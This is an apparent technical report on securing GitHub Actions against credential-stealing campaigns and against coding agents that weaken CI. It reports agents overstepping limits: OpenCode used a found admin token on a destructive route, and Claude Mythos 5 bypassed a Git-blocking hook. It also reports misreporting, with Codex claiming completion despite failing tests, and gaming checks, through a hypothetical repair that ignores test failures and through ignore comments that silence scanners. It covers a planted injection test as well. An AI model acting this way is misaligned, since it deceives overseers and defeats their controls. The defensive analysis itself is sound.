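The Copilot agent can write a pull request, and Copilot's reviewer can comment on it. After the agent pushes a correction, the reviewer marks its own comment as resolved, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Some projects don't allow a merge until every comment is resolved, and Copilot can now meet that condition for its own comments without a person. GitHub doesn't let the Copilot agent approve its own pull requests, but the September announcement doesn't explain whether Copilot's reviewer may approve them.

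A sensible compromise is to use the path setting to let Copilot approve changes to documentation, where an error does little damage, and require a person to approve changes to `.github/`, the tests, `package.json` and the files that contain Copilot's instructions. Tests are included because a weakened test affects every later change that relies on it. A team could also raise the required number of approvals from one to two when it turns the feature on, so that Copilot's review adds to a person's instead of replacing it.

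### Workflows planted in tens of thousands of repositories

Branch protection and required status checks do little when a stolen credential belongs to someone exempt from them, as attackers in the GhostAction campaign showed in October 2026. GitGuardian's *GhostAction campaign* reports that the first wave, a year earlier, stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories through workflows disguised as a security measure.

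The new wave was far larger. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), by 9 October the security company Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had added the malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories in about two days. One account belonged to Henry Wu, the original author of an Uber open-source project. The attackers used it to change 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

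The attackers most likely obtained access tokens from malware logs or collections of leaked credentials. They used the tokens to push a workflow named as a security audit straight to each repository's default branch, under the victim's name. The workflow collected the secrets that the repository's existing workflows used. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) adds that this version also searched the source code and its whole history for cloud and AI credentials, so deleting a key from the current files didn't protect it.

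Poireault (2026) reports in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* that the workflow had run successfully in affected repositories and was still on the default branches that Socket examined on 9 October. Some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade. By then, Socket had seen no resulting malicious packages on the Python or Rust registries.

Requiring a pull request would have blocked these direct pushes if the rule also applied to administrators. Many victims owned the repositories, so GitHub's default would have exempted their tokens. Even without the exemption, the attackers could have pushed the workflow to an unprotected branch, since it ran on a push to any branch.

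The November campaign, known as wfx-loot, began by testing what each stolen token could do. The security company Aikido counted harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories, opened from 4,837 accounts. About one in six of these pull requests went to a repository that the account didn't own but could write to, so a single developer's token can expose other people's projects. StepSecurity found that the attackers used valid tokens and worked much as a developer would, without exploiting a flaw in GitHub Actions. They then reversed each malicious commit and deleted the run, usually within a minute.

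| Campaign in 2026 | Where the attackers put their code | Did it run? | Would protecting `main` have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gheist, from September | new, unmerged branches | yes in private repositories, no in the public ones checked | no |
| GhostAction, October wave | default branches | yes | yes against these pushes, if administrators were bound |
| wfx-loot, November | default or throwaway branches | yes, in more than 1,800 repositories | only against pushes to `main` |

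Leaving a planted workflow in place also made later attacks easier. Zorz reports that in more than 100 repositories, wfx-loot's code went into the workflow files that GhostAction had left behind, although Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible.

None of these campaigns depended on an AI agent, but an agent that holds a developer's full token can push a workflow anywhere the developer can.

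### What the hold on suspicious runs caught

GitHub began holding suspicious runs in public repositories on 28 July 2026. Only a collaborator with write access can release a run, and they must approve it through a logged-in web session. An attacker or agent with only an access token therefore can't release it.

The hold worked well against Gheist. Every run in a public repository that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval, so the secrets never reached the log. The hold doesn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, where the same workflows ran. In some organisations, the attackers copied private code before planting the workflow, and hours later someone used the organisation's cloud credentials to look through the secrets it stored on Amazon's cloud service.

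The hold worked less well against the later campaigns. It was active in October and November, yet GhostAction's workflow ran in affected repositories, and wfx-loot's code ran in more than 1,800 repositories. GitHub hasn't published how it chooses which runs to hold. Gheist added a new file with the same name to branches with a recognisable pattern, while wfx-loot was often placed in a project's existing workflows and scripts, where it may be harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

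## How well do automated policy checks find and block these faults?

Maintainers can't know in advance which suspicious runs GitHub will hold. A policy check instead compares a workflow with a written rule, such as "every action must be pinned to a full hash". Maintainers can put the rule in the instructions an agent reads, in a scanner that reports violations, or in a GitHub setting that blocks the run or the merge.

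An agent may ignore or misread an instruction. A scanner's report changes nothing unless someone reads it or the project requires the scan to pass before merging. GitHub enforces its own settings whatever the agent does, but it offers only a few.

### Written rules for the agent

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how well a 278-word file of written rules controls coding agents. The rules included keeping credentials out of the code and implementing exactly what each task asked for. Dhuri gave four agents small programming projects with hidden tests and ran them with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

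Dhuri also gave three of the agents four tasks that tempted them to take a forbidden action. In the first, a service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have worked. In the second, a destructive shortcut was available, with a powerful token in a nearby file. In the third, a planted instruction told the agent to send its token to another address. In the fourth, a project file recommended an invented package that the task didn't need. For these tasks, the rules file included an extra rule against the forbidden action. Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts and, for the first three tasks, put a simple filter in front of the service to block forbidden requests.

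| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Hidden tests passed, rules file | Runs with a blocked attempt | Unfiltered runs where a forbidden request arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | not tested | not tested |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 5 of 30 | 6 of 15 |

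Codex lost almost a third of its score because of one rule in the file, which said that any request a client might repeat, such as a payment, must carry a key that prevents the program from processing it twice. Codex applied the rule in parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and the hidden tests failed because they sent no key. The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, so Dhuri considers Codex's interpretation defensible. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete, with its own tests passing, when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

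OpenCode made all five blocked attempts, three without the rules file and two with it. In one of the two attempts with the file, it sent seven requests to the destructive route, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file. Its final message then cited the rules file, which required a second person to confirm such an action.

The file may have helped in one respect, by making OpenCode less likely to use the powerful token it had found, but five runs are too few to be sure. OpenCode used the token in all five runs of the destructive task when the file was missing, whereas the token never reached the service when the file was present, although the filter had to block one attempt.

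Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the filter was in front of the service both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file. The results therefore can't show how often the file alone would have prevented a violation. None of the tasks involved a workflow file. The clearest finding is that four agents can read the same sentence in two ways, so a rules file is useful for guidance but unreliable as a security control. The filter blocked all 11 forbidden requests, but only because Dhuri could list them in advance.

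### What nine scanners find

Fares and colleagues ran nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories owned by large technology companies. They sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten kinds of weakness. Only zizmor had rules for all ten. Poutine covered seven, while actionlint and OpenSSF Scorecard covered five each. Of the other five scanners, Frizbee, pinny and scharf check only for unpinned dependencies, ggshield only for exposed secrets, and Semgrep only for injection and dangerous triggers.

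Scanners that cover the same weakness often report different numbers of cases. Scorecard reported 2,349 cases of excessive permissions and zizmor 2,296, but poutine reported 47 and actionlint 24. Scorecard reports every workflow that lacks a top-level `permissions:` block. Poutine checks permissions only in higher-risk situations, such as when an outsider's input can start the workflow.

To check the scanners' reports, the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand. They found 448 weaknesses, 330 of them unpinned dependencies. Only four of the 54 workflows had no weaknesses. The table shows the scanners' precision and recall for unpinned dependencies. Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it found.

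| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Frizbee | 100% | 73% |
| Pinny | 99% | 87% |
| Scharf | 99% | 90% |
| Scorecard | 89% | 98% |
| Zizmor | 100% | 14% |

The low recall measured for zizmor is out of date because the researchers used a version from June 2025, which by default accepted tags for GitHub's own actions. Version 1.20.0 began to require hashes for those too, according to zizmor's *Release Notes*.

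The results were worse for excessive permissions, injection and dangerous triggers, which the researchers assessed together. Zizmor found 71% of these faults, Scorecard 60% and poutine 4%. About 60% of Scorecard's reports were correct, compared with about 40% for the other two.

Fares and colleagues recommend that every project start with actionlint and poutine, and add a pinning scanner at the next level. Actionlint is good at finding syntax that GitHub can't run properly, and poutine produces relatively few reports to check. But neither checks for unpinned actions, and in the labelled sample they missed nearly all the excessive permissions. A team worried mainly about those two faults would do better to start with Scorecard or a current version of zizmor.

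None of the ten categories covers a test job that passes when its tests fail. Some scanners check for conditions that are always true by mistake, which can make a job run when it shouldn't. A condition that is never true can disable the tests. Since version 1.26.0, zizmor has skipped any job or step whose condition is plainly false, because code that can't run can't leak a secret. This is sensible for a security scanner, but it means that disabling a test job can also remove warnings about it.

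### How zizmor, CodeQL and Scorecard test for pinning and permissions

Zizmor reads each `uses:` line and, by default, reports any action that isn't pinned to a full hash, though maintainers can allow tags from owners they trust. Zizmor's *Audit Rules* also describes checks for some problems that pinning doesn't prevent. One looks for a commit that exists only in a fork, and another compares the hash with the version comment beside it. A third reports certain actions that download the latest version of a tool, even if the action itself is pinned.

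zizmor checks permissions at the top of the workflow and in each job. It reports a file with no `permissions:` block, as well as a top-level block that gives every job a write permission only one needs. The recommended fix is to write `permissions: {}` at the top, which removes all access, and then grant each job the permissions it needs. The file doesn't show exactly which permissions a job needs, so the documentation suggests a separate GitHub tool that helps identify them.

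CodeQL's pinning check is narrower because it covers only third-party actions, and GitHub rates it as a warning of medium precision. It is only in two extended sets of checks, so projects that run only the default set don't get it. CodeQL also looks for missing permissions blocks, as GitHub's 2025 trial showed. Fares and colleagues left CodeQL out of their comparison because its YAML parser isn't open source and they couldn't run the workflow rules locally, so there are no comparable accuracy figures for it.

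Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation, assesses a whole repository, including its general security practices. Its pinning check also covers software that a workflow installs with a package manager. This broader definition of pinning helps explain its high recall and lower precision.

### Repairs that stay on the main branch

A scan of pull requests to `main` does not cover a project's other branches. Many projects keep a separate branch for each released version, with its own copy of the workflows, and someone has to copy ("backport") each security fix to that branch.

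Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured how often projects fix a workflow weakness but leave it on their release branches. They ran zizmor on workflow files before and after 1.9 million commits, and counted a commit as a security fix if it removed at least one reported weakness and added none. They found 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects, then looked for the same weaknesses on those projects' 474,490 release branches.

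| Release branches | Share |
|---|---|
| Still had the weakness | 47.3% |
| No longer had it, or never did | 16.6% |
| Didn't contain the workflow | 36.1% |

Among branches that contained the workflow, 74.0% still had the weakness. The figure was 91.6% for unpinned actions and 81.7% for excessive permissions, but only 33.0% for dangerous triggers. Maintainers may have focused more on the faults that outsiders can exploit most directly.

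Deliberate backports were rare. Of the branches without the weakness, just over half had lost it on the same day as the main branch, most likely through an automatic merge. Only about a quarter had lost it more than a day after the main branch, with a median delay of 243 days. One project, `azle`, accounted for more than a quarter of these backports.

Some of the remaining faults probably don't matter, because nobody uses the branch any more. Ma and colleagues reported 176 cases to maintainers and sent a patch with each. Maintainers confirmed 44 and rejected 62, most often because they had no plans to maintain the branch. They had resolved 16 cases, two by merging a patch and 14 by deleting the branch. Still, in a sample of branches, more than half of those with a weakness had received a commit within the past two years. Old branches can also be dangerous, as the Nx attack showed, but deleting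 abandoned ones is easier than repairing them.

Copying the fix by hand is tedious because projects with at least one unrepaired branch averaged 31 such branches, and the jobs on them often had different names or steps. The researchers built a tool that turns the original fix into a list of intended changes, finds the matching jobs and steps on each branch, and looks up the hash of the action version used there. If the tool can't place a change, a language model proposes a revised list, but the tool still makes the edits.

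In a test on 12,000 files, this method produced an acceptable repair for 67.9%. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced one for 49.5% when it rewrote whole files. A repair counted as acceptable if the fault was gone and automatic checks found no new faults or unrelated changes. The researchers ran only 17 of the repaired workflows, and all 17 worked.

One of those checks verifies that a repair doesn't change other jobs' permissions. The researchers say they included it because any explicit `permissions:` block silences zizmor's warning, whatever access the block grants. This seems to conflict with zizmor's documentation, where the example of excessive permissions is an explicit block that grants write access.

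### Four faults in one repair

Suppose a project's only job, `build`, tests every pull request and publishes a release when someone pushes a version tag. The job starts to fail, and a developer asks an agent to repair it. The agent works on a branch of the same repository and proposes this version.

```yaml
permissions: write-all
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    env:
      RELEASE_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.RELEASE_TOKEN }}
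    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@692973e3d937129bcbf40652eb9f2f61becf3332 # v4.1.7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: example/setup-database@v2
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
        continue-on-error: true
      - run: ./release.sh
        if: startsWith(github.ref, 'refs/tags/v')
```

Each change removes a possible cause of failure. The first line gives every job write access. The `env:` lines make the release token available to every step, though only the last one needs it. To supply a missing database, the agent added a third-party action referenced by tag. `continue-on-error` lets the job pass when the tests fail. The release step also runs after a failed test, so the project could publish a broken version.

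| Control | When it acts | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file that forbids all four | while the agent writes | whatever the agent follows | whatever it misreads or ignores |
| Zizmor, default settings | on the pull request | write access, tagged action | token, ignored test failures |
| CodeQL, extended checks | when the project scans | tagged action | probably the other three |
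| Scorecard | when the project scans | tagged action, probably write access | token, ignored test failures |
| GitHub rule requiring full hashes | when the workflow tries to run | tagged action | the other three |
| Required `build` check | before the merge | none | all four |
| Code owner's review | before the merge | whatever the owner notices | whatever the owner misses |
| Separate required workflow with the main branch's tests | before the merge | failures in those tests | the other three |

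The Require lockfile policy would also stop the tagged action at first, but the agent could get past it by adding the action to the lockfile. GitHub's execution protections would have no effect if they allow the agent to start this workflow. A read-only default would also have no effect.

When a control runs, shown in the "when" column, matters as much as what it catches. The sample workflow in zizmor's documentation runs the scanner on every pull request, but the agent's version of `build` starts at the same time. Because the pull request comes from a branch of the same repository, the job can receive the release token. The tagged action may therefore run with the token and write access before zizmor reports it. A required scan can still block the merge, but it can't prevent a leak that happens before the scan finishes.

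GitHub's hash rule blocks an unpinned action before it runs. If the agent then pins the action, the run can go ahead with the other three faults still present. Pinning keeps the third-party code from changing, but that code still receives both credentials.

Scanning earlier gives better protection. van Kemenade runs zizmor through a tool that checks files before each commit, so it can report faults before they reach GitHub. But this check runs where the agent works, and an agent can bypass it, as Claude Mythos 5 did with a hook that blocked Git commands.

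The release token is the hardest fault to catch with a scanner. Zizmor's default rule reports workflows that load all of a project's secrets at once, but this workflow loads a single secret by name. A stricter rule reports secrets in jobs without an environment. Since version 1.24.0, zizmor has shown those reports only in "auditor", its most detailed mode, because the rule produced many false positives and negatives.

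The best fix is for maintainers to move publishing to a separate job, store the token in an environment that only release tags can use, and delete the original repository secret. The `build` job then can't receive the token on a pull request, even if someone references it in the workflow file. Zizmor can't check where GitHub stores a secret, so it would accept a job that names an environment even if the token were still available to the whole repository.

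A required workflow in another repository is the strongest automatic check in the table for the ignored test failures, provided it takes its test commands from `main`. A small script could also reject `continue-on-error` on a test step, but the project would have to write it and allow for legitimate uses.

### Who can change the rules

An agent that can edit the repository can often edit the checks too. A pull request can change a rules file like any other text file, before the next agent reads it. The scanner's workflow is also in the repository, and if it uses the `pull_request` trigger, an agent could add `continue-on-error` to the scan as easily as to the tests.

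According to zizmor's configuration guide, a `zizmor.yml` file can make the scanner ignore a particular line or a whole workflow. Maintainers can also ignore a finding with a comment beside the line. These exceptions are useful when the scanner is wrong, but an agent trying to get a pull request through could add one instead of repairing the fault.

The `CODEOWNERS` file should therefore cover the scanner's settings as well as the workflow directory. A `zizmor.yml` at the top of the repository would fall outside the `/.github/` line in the earlier example, so it needs its own line. An organisation can also run zizmor with the `--no-ignores` option from a required workflow in a protected repository. This option overrides all these exceptions, so the scan reports every known false alarm again. Projects may then have to change harmless code to pass or ask a central team to change the policy.

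Pull requests can't change GitHub's own policies, so these policies are the strongest of the three kinds of control, as long as the agent doesn't have an administrator's token.

Scanners can also introduce risks. The attacks on Trivy and Xygeni used actions that projects had added for security. Because of a flaw, Zizmor 1.27.0 logged any GitHub credential it received. The developers fixed this in the next version. Maintainers should pin the scanner and run it in a separate job with a read-only token and no other secrets, as Zizmor's sample workflow does.

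### False alarms and delay

People's work on the reports takes more time than the scans themselves. In the comparison, zizmor took a median of 0.11 seconds per workflow, poutine 0.22, Scorecard 0.25, actionlint 0.40 and Semgrep 28. The repositories had about seven workflows each, so scanning one repository's workflows in sequence would take more than three minutes with Semgrep and less than three seconds with any of the other four.

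Estimates of how many of zizmor's reports are false differ widely. Fares and colleagues found that only 23% of its reports were correct across seven kinds of weakness, and that it found 59% of the real faults. Ma and colleagues found that 96.8% of its reports were correct in a sample of 200 files, and that it found 99.1% of the real faults. They used a newer version, but that probably explains only part of the difference. They reviewed zizmor's own findings and looked for any it had missed, while Fares and colleagues labelled the workflows using their own categories and then compared those labels with zizmor's reports. Zizmor may well apply its rules accurately and still report many things that another reviewer wouldn't call a weakness.

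Some reports are too broad to act on. Scorecard reported missing security tools in 2,638 of the 2,722 workflows, though a project doesn't need such a tool in every workflow. Others become wrong when GitHub changes. Versions of zizmor before 1.32.0 don't support lockfiles, so they still recommend replacing tags with hashes even when a lockfile fixes the commit. Rules can also conflict. In March 2026, environment secrets worked properly with reusable workflows only if the caller passed on all its secrets, which zizmor also reports as a fault.

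GitHub's policies can also cause delays, because they stop work until someone complies. For example, its hash rule doesn't count an action in the project's own repository as pinned if the workflow refers to it with the older `./` form. The newer `$/` form, available since July 2026, does count. A project that turns on the rule without updating its `./` references may block its own harmless code.

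Automatic fixes save some of this work, but they need review. In Ma and colleagues' test, zizmor's repair mode produced an acceptable result for only 22.2% of files. For another 56.4%, the checks rejected the result because it included unrelated changes. Many of those changes may have been harmless or even useful, since the test accepted only changes related to the original fix. Zizmor had no automatic repair for excessive permissions.

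Fares and colleagues advise making the scanning job fail whenever it finds a fault. That is reasonable for pinning, where nearly all reports were correct and the repair is usually simple. Enforcing every rule at once would probably stop work in most existing projects, since 50 of the 54 labelled workflows had at least one weakness. A project can block unpinned actions first, review the permissions reports for a few weeks, and then block those that prove reliable. For the rest, a person should decide whether to make an exception. An agent that has to get past a false alarm to finish its task may learn from the project's files that adding an ignore comment is the normal solution.
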